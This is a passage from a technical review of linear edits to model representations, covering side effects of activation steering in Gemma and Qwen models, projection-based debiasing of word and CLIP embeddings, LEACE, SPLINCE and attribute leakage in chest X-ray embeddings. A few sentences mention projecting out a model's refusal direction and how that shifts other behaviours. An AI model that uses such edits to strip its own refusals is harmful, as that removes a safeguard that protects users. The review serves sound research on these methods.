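For each of 67 behaviours, they computed a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each direction on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Each entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix is the slope of one behaviour's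 score against the steering strength of one direction. They counted a direction as a valid source only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 sources in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though Ong and colleagues tested these in only a few cases.

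Most of these effects fall along a single axis, from terse to elaborate, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Directions that push a model towards the elaborate end increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and reduce punchy or minimal answers. The evidence suggests that the judge did not create this pattern by giving long answers higher marks on everything. In unsteered answers, the strongest shared pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance in the scores, and adjusting the scores for answer length did not remove the axis.

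About half of the significant effects lie mostly outside the axis, including many that involve safety-related behaviours in the two Gemma models.

A second language model mostly agreed with the judge's scores, but a human check covered only 15 behaviours, with one of the researchers as the rater. The rater's ranking of the answers met the agreed standard on four of the 15. The broad pattern is probably reliable, since it appears in three models, but individual scores are less so.

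### Why similarity between directions predicts so little

A low cosine between a steering direction and the direction of a behaviour is weak evidence that steering will leave that behaviour unchanged, though engineers sometimes rely on it as a check. In the cross-effect matrix, the cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, and which version worked best differed between models. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction didn't usefully predict its effect on refusal.

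Side effects are often asymmetric, so cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions, cannot fully predict them. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant.

Adding the direction for one behaviour can strengthen a second behaviour even when adding the second's direction weakens the first. Suppose an engineer adds a = (1, 0) to produce behaviour A and b = (0.6, 0.8) to produce behaviour B, and later layers detect A by taking the dot product with (1, −1) and B by taking it with (0.5, 1). Adding a raises A by 1, and adding b raises B by 1.1, so both directions work as intended. But adding a also raises B by 0.5, while adding b lowers A by 0.2. The cosine between a and b is 0.6 in either order,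 so it can't predict both effects. They differ because the direction that produces a behaviour is not the direction that detects it.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues built this difference into a forecast that needs only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model:

1. Record the hidden states at the layer where the steering would act and at a layer four or five layers later.
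2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe pⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later hidden state.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. For a steering direction v, compute Wv, an estimate of what the added vector has become by the later layer. The forecast for behaviour j is the dot product (Wv)·pⱼ.

Steering should strengthen the behaviour if the forecast is positive and weaken it if the forecast is negative. The method also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because all it needs for the affected behaviour is a probe.

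To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues compared the predicted and measured order of the side effects, using behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation, was between 0.27 and 0.39. Using plain cosine instead gave 0.14 to 0.28. Repeated measurements of the matrix would correlate at about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecast leaves most of the structure unexplained. Most of the error seems to come from the probes, since replacing Wv with the shift measured in a steered run improved the results modestly at best.

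Among the tenth of effects with the largest forecasts, the forecast predicted the sign correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain cosine was correct 66–75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and in a matched comparison the forecast led by 1 to 4 points, which is within the noise. The forecast is clearly better than cosine at ranking side effects and at covering behaviours without a steering direction, but not clearly better at predicting sign.

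It is less useful for finding the biggest side effects. Some behaviours change no matter which direction one steers, so it worked better to list the behaviours that had changed most under other directions. That requires having already steered the model in many ways.

### What may carry over to projection

With additive steering, one forecast covers all inputs. For projection, the same linear approximation predicts a change in behaviour j that depends on the hidden state h:

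−(h·r) × (Wr)·pⱼ

The second factor is fixed for a given direction and behaviour, but the first varies with the input and can change sign, as it did for the token scores after the last layer, so averaging over all prompts would hide part of the effect.

For ordinary prompts as a group, the sign of the change depends on their average component along r, which was negative in Dang and Ngo's Llama models and positive in Gemma-2-9B. An edit that removes refusal could therefore raise confidence in one model and lower it in another, even if both represented confidence in the same way. This may have happened in Fafuła's models, but nobody has measured the relevant components in them. Fafuła suggests comparing each model's refusal direction with an axis for optimism or caution. Wr and a probe would probably make a better test than the angle between two directions, since cosines did poorly in the cross-effect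 matrix.

The formula would need more work before an engineer could rely on it. Ong and colleagues steered at one layer and predicted the result a few layers later, whereas projection usually acts at every layer and removes part of what W predicts the intermediate layers will write. They also kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay fluent. Even then, the response departed from a straight line in 12–23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Removing a large component completely may take the model further from the range where a linear forecast works.

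The terse-to-elaborate axis is more likely to carry over, because it probably reflects how the later layers respond to a disturbance, and those layers are the same whether an engineer adds or removes a vector. Both of Fafuła's edited models gave longer confessions, which fits this explanation, but four to seven extra words in one sentence is weak evidence. Optimism isn't among the 67 behaviours, so the matrix can't be used to tell whether it belongs to the same pattern.

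## Projection in embeddings for search and classification

In search and classification, the software projects each embedding once and then compares it with other vectors, usually by cosine similarity. Side effects therefore appear as changes in search rankings or labels.

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, use the example of a photograph of a landbird over water. Image models often mistake such birds for waterbirds, because the waterbirds in their training data mostly appear on water. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. The photograph is at (0.7, 0.3), the label "waterbird" at (0.4, −0.6) and the label "landbird" at (−0.4, 0.6). The model picks the label whose dot product with the photograph is higher, so it wrongly picks "waterbird" (0.1,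 against −0.1 for "landbird").

| Direction removed from the photograph | Photograph afterwards | Score for "waterbird" | Score for "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Water exactly, (1, 0) | (0, 0.3) | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| An imperfect estimate, (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.02, 0.22) | −0.14 | 0.14 |

Both projections correct the label. But the imperfect estimate includes a small "landbird" component, so projecting it out also removes more than a quarter of the embedding's information about the bird and leaves a narrower margin.

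In the full method, Adila and colleagues use a language model to identify features that are likely to mislead the classifier and features that should help it. They project out the first kind and strengthen the second. Across nine image and text datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 15.98% on the group of examples where the classifier did worst. The gain can't be attributed to projection alone, since the method also strengthens useful features.

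### The gender direction in word embeddings

In their 2016 experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction out of all words except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They collected 218 of these exceptions using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which brought the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million. A further step, equalising, adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differed only in gender, so that "babysit" was equally close to both. As a side effect, equalising erases the distinction that "grandfather" can also be a verb, as in "grandfather a regulation", while "grandmother" has no such use.

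To test the result, they generated the 150 best analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The share of analogies that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on two standard word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by at most 0.4 points.

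However, the edit almost guaranteed the drop in stereotyped analogies. The generator searches for pairs of words whose difference points the same way as the difference between "she" and "he", and after the projection, no two neutral words differ in that direction. The analogies therefore couldn't be used to test whether gender still affected which neutral words were close to one another.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this directly. They measured how far each neutral word had leaned towards "he" or "she" before the projection, then looked for traces of that leaning in the edited vectors:

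- They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and had an algorithm sort all 1,000 into two clusters by closeness alone.
- For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own former leaning.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | Before the projection | After the projection |
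|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their former leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between former leaning and neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Accuracy of the classifier on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% |

After projection, the words still mostly grouped by their former gender leaning. Gonen and Goldberg found a similar result in an embedding trained from the start to confine gender to one coordinate. Its clusters matched the former leaning for 85.6% of the words, and a classifier predicted the leaning with 96.53% accuracy.

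Their explanation is that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. A short calculation shows why. Let a and b be unit vectors with components aᵣ and bᵣ along the gender direction. Projecting and rescaling changes their cosine from a·b to

(a·b − aᵣbᵣ) / √((1 − aᵣ²)(1 − bᵣ²))

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender component had an average size of 0.08 across 327 occupations. If two occupations each have a component of 0.08, projection lowers the numerator of their cosine similarity by only 0.0064. Even if both components were 0.3, it would fall by 0.09. Projection moves "nurse" away from "she", but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

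The projection has more effect on words that have little in common besides gender. By one measure from Bolukbasi and colleagues, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Before the projection, "receptionist" was among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" and away from "football". Afterwards it was no longer in the top five, which now included "infielder" and "major leaguer".

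Some of the surviving clusters may reflect subject matter more than gender. The strongly male words included "rookie" and "training camp", and the strongly female ones included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so an algorithm that separated sport from clothing would recover much of the original gender split. Removing that structure would remove information about the words' subjects. However, as Gonen and Goldberg point out, a program that screens CVs could still learn to favour words from the male cluster, even if none of them has a gender component.

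### Directions built from text prompts

Models such as CLIP embed images and captions in the same space. To classify a photograph without further training, one embeds a caption for each label, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", and picks the caption closest to the image. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) also used captions to find the unwanted directions. For bird photographs, they embedded eight descriptions of backgrounds, such as "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of a beach", and projected the subspace spanned by these embeddings out of the label embeddings.

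They did not project the image embeddings. Projecting the same subspace out of an image embedding as well would not change the image's predicted label. If P is an orthogonal projection, c a label embedding and x an image embedding, then (Pc)·(Px) = (Pc)·x, and rescaling the image embedding multiplies its scores for all labels by the same factor.

Chuang and colleagues ran tests on two datasets. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds regardless of the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it has to tell blond hair from dark hair regardless of the person's gender. Each dataset has four groups, such as landbirds on water. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets, for two versions of CLIP.

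| Model and dataset | No edit | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% (77.3%) | 48.1% (83.6%) | 74.0% (78.7%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% (84.4%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 68.8% (84.5%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

Plain projection helped on Waterbirds but hurt on CelebA. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, it raised average accuracy by 4.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, so anyone who checked only the average would have seen an improvement. The paper prints identical figures for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The CelebA entry is more likely to be correct, because a second table in the paper repeats it.

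Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to the estimated subspace, which is partly wrong because a handful of prompts describes a background or a gender only roughly. Another possible cause is that they removed the embeddings of the prompts themselves rather than the differences between them. "Waterbird" had a cosine similarity of 0.65 even with the land prompts, presumably because all such captions have a lot in common, and the projection removes this shared part too. Adila and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the embedding of one description from that of its opposite, such as "land background" from "water background".

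The calibration adds pairs of captions that should mean the same once the unwanted attribute is gone. On CelebA there were only two pairs, a male and a female celebrity with dark hair and a male and a female celebrity with blond hair. The calibrated matrix P stays close to the plain projection P₀ while bringing the members of each pair together. It minimises

|P − P₀|² + (λ/n) Σ |Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ|²

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two captions of a pair, n is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the second term. The solution is

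P = P₀ (I + (λ/n) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse matrix shrinks the directions along which the pairs differ and leaves other directions unchanged. If the squared differences along one of its principal directions sum to q, the matrix multiplies the component along that direction by 1/(1 + λq/n), where n is the number of pairs. With two pairs and λ = 1,000, the value used in these experiments, a component with q = 0.02 shrinks to 1/11 of its length. The calibration can therefore suppress a gender difference that the original prompts did not capture.

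The calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases. The pairs worked only when they named the class. When Chuang and colleagues left out the bird or hair colour and used pairs such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy dropped to 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is far below the unedited model's. Matched examples matter here for the same reason as in language models.

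They also tested image search with queries such as "a photo of a smart person", which ought to return a balanced set of faces. In one version of CLIP, the gender skew in the top 1,000 results fell from 0.206 to 0.102 on a logarithmic scale, which means the more common gender made up roughly 55% of the results instead of 61%. In a larger version, the gender skew hardly changed (from 0.206 to 0.200), but the skew by race fell from 0.768 to 0.461. Such queries have no correct answers, so the test couldn't measure whether the search became worse at finding what people ask for.

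### Removing a subspace and restoring its average

An alternative to projection overwrites the individual coordinates that best predict an attribute. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this barely works. Overwriting the 100 coordinates of a 512-dimensional CLIP embedding that were most informative about gender lowered a new probe's accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Those coordinates also overlapped with the ones for other attributes. For example, 37 of them were also among the 100 most informative about race, where about 20 would be expected by chance.

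They therefore removed several directions with iterative nullspace projection. Removing five directions for age lowered a probe's accuracy for age from 60.2% to 30.0% and barely affected accuracy for race and gender. Removing ten lowered accuracy for age only to 29.6%, but lowered it from 69.6% to 30.8% for race and from 94.0% to 55.5% for gender, so the extra five directions had almost nothing to do with age.

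After the projection, Zhao and colleagues add a neutral component back to every edited vector. To compute it, they average the embeddings of the images for which a separate classifier is least sure of the attribute, and keep the part of this average that lies in the removed subspace. Every embedding then has the same component in that subspace instead of zero, as in the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues.

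They removed five directions, then classified photographs into 52 occupations and searched 1,000 images using captions without gendered words. Each table cell shows the value before and after the full edit.

| Model | Accuracy, occupations | Group gap, occupations | Correct image ranked first | Gender skew in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 51.9% → 51.4% | 11.1 → 9.6 | 57.2% → 57.0% | 0.188 → 0.118 |
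| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 52.2% → 51.3% | 11.6 → 9.9 | 58.9% → 59.7% | 0.172 → 0.070 |
| XVLM | 55.7% → 54.3% | 11.7 → 9.9 | 80.8% → 79.1% | 0.236 → 0.186 |

The edit reduced the gap by 14–16% and the skew by 21–59%, while accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% across four fairness measures. The edit's lead over overwriting coordinates was much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.21 on the group gap, with standard deviations of around 0.8. The probes are therefore stronger evidence for the subspace view than the occupation results.

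The group gap is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the average difference between two demographic groups in how often the model predicts each occupation. Since each group's predictions add up to 100%, this average can't exceed 3.8 points with 52 occupations. The paper's figures of about 10 points must come from a different formula, perhaps the difference in accuracy within each occupation.

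Restoring the average raised accuracy slightly compared with projection alone, by 1.3 points in ResNet-50, 0.3 in ViT-B/32 and 0.6 in XVLM, and changed the group gap by at most 0.06. Only the ResNet-50 gain is clearly larger than the standard deviations, which were between 0.5 and 0.7. A small effect makes sense because adding the same vector to every image can correct an overall shift towards certain labels but can't recover what the projection removed from a particular image.

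### Documents from different sources and languages

In text search, the unwanted attribute is often a document's origin. Suppose a researcher has a German summary of a court case and wants to find the Italian summary of the same case. Let the first coordinate of an embedding be the language and the other two the subject of the case:

- German summary of case A, the query: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Italian summary of case A: (−0.8, 0.6, 0)
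- German summary of case B: (0.8, 0, 0.6)

The query's dot product is −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28 with the Italian summary and 0.64 with the unrelated German case, so the search returns the wrong case. Without the language coordinate, the scores are 0.36 and 0, and the Italian summary ranks first.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real documents with ten embedding models. It used LEACE, which hides an attribute from all linear classifiers, to remove information about either the source or the language from the embeddings. In the search tasks, each document had one counterpart in the collection, and the table shows how often the search ranked that counterpart first.

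| Task | Model | Attribute removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | E5-large | Language | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | MiniLM | Language | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Swiss court cases, French and Italian | E5-large | Language | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| US Supreme Court cases, Wikipedia and LexisNexis | E5-small | Source | 17.6% | 35.3% |
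| News in English and other languages | E5-large | Language | 43.6% | 59.2% |

The E5 models are multilingual, and their embeddings evidently already encoded what the Swiss cases were about, but the language component obscured it. MiniLM is not multilingual and gained little, because removing the language component can't enable a model to represent the meaning of German text.

Fan and colleagues also grouped bill summaries, newspaper articles and executive orders into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy topics. Without the edit, some clusters contained mostly documents from one source. Removing source information from the embeddings improved the match with the topics for every model and every combination of sources. For one small model on bills and newspapers, the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's main topic rose from 38.0% to 54.9%. The smallest gains were about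 a tenth of a point.

To look for side effects, they fitted the edit on political or legal texts and applied it unchanged to 16 standard tests of search and sentence similarity. No score fell by more than 0.009 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because if the documents in a test all come from one kind of source, they hardly differ along the removed direction, and deleting it does not change their ranking.

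Removing the first principal component instead needs no labels but was much less reliable. It works when the source or language is the largest difference between the documents. For E5-small on the Wikipedia and LexisNexis summaries, it did as well as LEACE (35.6% against 35.3%). For MiniLM, it left the rate unchanged at 23.1%, while LEACE raised it to 31.3%.

Applying the edit to other legal texts reduced MiniLM's score on a search task about corporate lobbying from 0.864 to between 0.012 and 0.016, and cut scores on all the other legal search tasks by more than half. Losses this large are odd, because the edit deletes only one of MiniLM's 384 dimensions. LEACE also deletes a single direction when there are two sources, and it did no such damage. Fan and colleagues don't explain the drop, so how they applied the component to new texts may have contributed to it.

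LEACE needs a label for every document used to fit it, and enough documents per label. Removing source information didn't help with English news from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of multilingual search in which LEACE gave mixed results. They suggest that short queries may benefit less than whole documents do.

### Leakage within task classes

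Many pairs of attributes are correlated, as sources and topics often are. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, shows that removing one attribute of such a pair across a whole dataset can leave it predictable among examples that have the same value of the other. Its main case is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because that reveals past treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat pneumothorax, and in the 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

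Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, with or without a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, because otherwise the score would help predict the tube. The simplest way to do this while still distinguishing images with pneumothorax from those without it is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube.

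| Average score after the shift | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |

Both columns now average 0.11, so the score carries no information about tubes across the whole dataset. Among patients with a pneumothorax, however, it still separates the untreated, at 1, from the treated, at 0.23. A treated pneumothorax has also become hard to distinguish from a healthy lung, at 0. The paper proves more generally that when two attributes are associated, any edit that hides one from linear classifiers, both overall and within each class of the other, must also remove all linear signal about the other.

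After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still tell images with a tube from images without one among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. Yet the embeddings looked safe by two common checks. A linear probe for tubes scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, which LEACE guarantees. An attacker who had only the embeddings reached 0.804 on new images, less than the 0.886 from guessing by diagnosis alone.

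Projection also harmed the intended use, detecting pneumothorax. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. A small neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so the embeddings still contained information about the diagnosis in a form that linear probes couldn't use.

The conflict in the proof explains only part of the leakage, because it concerns linear signals and the best linear attacker reached only 0.606 within diagnoses. Most of the rest was nonlinear information, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover. The same was true for CelebA, where the researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four embedding models. After LEACE, attackers who knew one attribute of a pair predicted the other with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. For CLIP, a linear attacker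 reached only 0.579. The X-ray result comes from a single pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

An edit can even increase the leakage. One method for medical images subtracts the average effect of tubes from the embedding of each image recorded as having one. Since most patients with tubes have a pneumothorax, that average contains much of the difference between sick and healthy lungs, and subtracting it marks the patients with tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural-network attacker's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited embeddings, depending on the model.

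The researchers propose equalising the average embeddings with and without a tube, separately within each diagnosis. This restored the linear pneumothorax probe to 0.865, but attackers who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.767 when inferring treatment history. The change recovers most of the usefulness lost with LEACE but does not make the treatment history any more private. On CelebA, the benefit was clear only for strongly associated attributes.

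## Projections designed to spare other information

Plain projection removes everything along r, including contributions from other concepts. Several newer edits are meant to remove less. Most of them start from a precise definition of removing a concept, which allows edits other than plain projection.

### Linear guardedness

Edited vectors linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor can use them to predict the concept better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, such as squared error or cross-entropy. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to the groups with and without the concept having equal averages, and to every coordinate having zero covariance with the concept's label.

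The first equivalence relies on the fact that, for a convex error, the average error over a group is never smaller than the error of the group's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average vector. If all groups have the same average vector, a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear predictor.

Accuracy is not a convex measure, so a threshold can still help tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose one group has the values 1, 1 and −2 and the other is always 0. Both average 0, but the rule "above 0.5" correctly identifies two thirds of the first group with no false positives. A linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss would still learn to give every input the same prediction.

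Let s be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of x and the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, s points along the difference in means. An edit of the form x′ = Px + b guards the concept exactly when Ps = 0. Orthogonal projection is only one way to meet this condition. Every matrix P that meets it deletes the direction of s, but these matrices can differ in where they send the edited vectors.

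### The smallest edit that guards a concept

LEACE chooses the edit with the smallest average squared change. Let μ be the mean of x and Σ its covariance matrix. For one concept, the formula follows in four steps:

1. The best linear prediction of the label from x is, up to a constant, t = sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).
2. The covariance of x with t is ΣΣ⁻¹s = s, the same as its covariance with the label. Anything computed linearly from x is therefore uncorrelated with the concept exactly when it is uncorrelated with t.
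3. The variance of t is sᵀΣ⁻¹s, so the part of x that t predicts is s t / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).
4. Subtracting that part gives

x′ = x − s (sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

No smaller edit works, because coordinates that are uncorrelated with t can't reproduce any of the part that step 4 subtracts.

For example, let the mean be zero, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and s = (1, 0). Then sᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 2/3, so the formula subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first coordinate and leaves (x₂/2, x₂). The mean squared change is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Orthogonal projection leaves (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second, which is correlated with the first but not with the concept.

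Orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point without a component along r. The LEACE edit can be smaller because guarding a concept only requires that component to be uncorrelated with the concept, not zero. *LEACE* also proves that the same edit is smallest however one weights the dimensions in the squared distance. This partly answers the objection that a model may depend heavily on directions in which its hidden states vary little.

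LEACE uses the two directions that the neuroimaging distinction separated. It measures the concept along Σ⁻¹s, the direction of a least-squares probe, and subtracts along s, the difference in means. In the earlier example, where h = (agreement + formality, formality), projecting out the difference in means left (0, formality). If agreement and formality are uncorrelated, LEACE instead leaves (formality, formality), removing only agreement.

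When s is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σs is a multiple of s, LEACE reduces to projecting out s and adding a constant, like the affine edit with μ as its reference point. If μ also has no component along s, the constant is zero and LEACE is identical to orthogonal projection. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *MidSteer* for vectors with mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, for which every direction is an eigenvector. The hidden states of language models have a large common mode and strongly unequal variances, so LEACE and orthogonal projection will usually differ.

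LEACE leaves some variation along s, which is a drawback for controlling behaviour. In the example, the first coordinate still varies as x₂/2. If a later layer triggers the behaviour whenever that coordinate is large, some inputs will still trigger it, though no longer specifically those with the concept.

### What the smaller edit saves

*LEACE* compared the two edits inside running language models in 2023. The edits targeted part of speech, with 18 categories, in the input of every layer. The researchers fitted each layer's edit on hidden states that the earlier edits had already changed, which avoids the stale directions that Henry suspected. The table shows the models' loss in predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

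| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Both edits removed the same linear information, but orthogonal projection did much more damage than LEACE. Part of the gap may come from the constant, which the orthogonal version lacked. Even after LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than word frequencies alone would, which would score 2.66 on the Pythia models' text. But part of speech is central to predicting words, and removing a narrow behaviour such as sycophancy should do far less damage.

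The researchers removed gender from stored BERT embeddings of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The embeddings still contained nonlinear or indirect traces of gender, and the retrained classifier evidently used some of them.

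### SPLINCE and the covariance with a task

LEACE treats all other information alike. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition for information that someone has named in advance. If v is the covariance of x with the label of a task, their method SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE) requires

Ps = 0 and Pv = v

and picks the smallest edit that satisfies both. Suppose v = (1, 1) in the example above. In two dimensions, the conditions leave only one possible matrix.

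| Edit | Edited vector | Mean squared change | Covariance with the task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | (1, 1) |

All three edited vectors contain only x₂, so a linear classifier trained afresh on any of them could make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds generally as long as the training doesn't penalise large weights. The choice between these edits matters mainly when the components that use the vectors are fixed, as the later layers of a running model are.

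They tested this by editing the last layer of three Llama models and using the unchanged output weights to predict "he" or "she" after sentences about professions. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to remove the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows the factor by which one extra unit of each score multiplied the odds of "he", with 1 meaning no influence.

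| Model | Score | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

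All three edits slightly reversed the stereotype. Orthogonal projection lost most of the factual signal, and LEACE lost less. SPLINCE kept the covariance exactly, but the influence of the factual score rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by about 30% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance in the hidden states evidently does not guarantee preserving the behaviour that depends on it. In a second test, where the models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of the three models.

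### When the concept and the task are correlated

If most professors in a dataset are men, the average difference between professors and others includes some of the difference between men and women. The vectors s and v then point in similar directions, and removing one removes much of the other. Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly the two attributes were associated in biographies (professor and gender) and online comments (toxicity and language), then tested on data without the association. The stronger the association, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and orthogonal projection, both in average accuracy and in accuracy on the worst-performing group. The classifiers were retrained, but with a penalty on large weights, so the choice of edit could still affect the results.

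Sparing other information requires a larger edit. If v = (1, 0.1) in the example, SPLINCE must turn x into (10x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 182 instead of 2. If v is parallel to s, no edit can satisfy both conditions. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort vectors and sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory to predict when it will beat LEACE.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proved that keeping linear signal about an associated task conflicts with hiding the concept within each of the task's classes. This conflict also applies to SPLINCE, which keeps that signal by design, so the concept must remain linearly predictable within at least one class. An engineer who needs to hide the concept within every class has to give up some of the task signal.

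### Protecting named directions

Sometimes an engineer knows which behaviour must not change and has a direction for it. Let b be the unwanted direction, with length one, and let a set of perpendicular unit vectors span the protected subspace. Subtracting from b its components in that subspace leaves a vector u that is perpendicular to every protected direction. Adding or subtracting multiples of u therefore can't change a representation's component along any protected direction.

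There are two ways to use u. One is to project it out. The other, from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, subtracts enough of u to bring the reading along the whole of b to zero:

h′ = h − (b·h / u·u) u

Suppose b = (0.6, 0.8) and the protected direction is (1, 0), so u = (0, 0.8). The table shows both edits for h = (2, 1).

| Edit | Edited vector | Protected reading | Reading along b | Length of the change |
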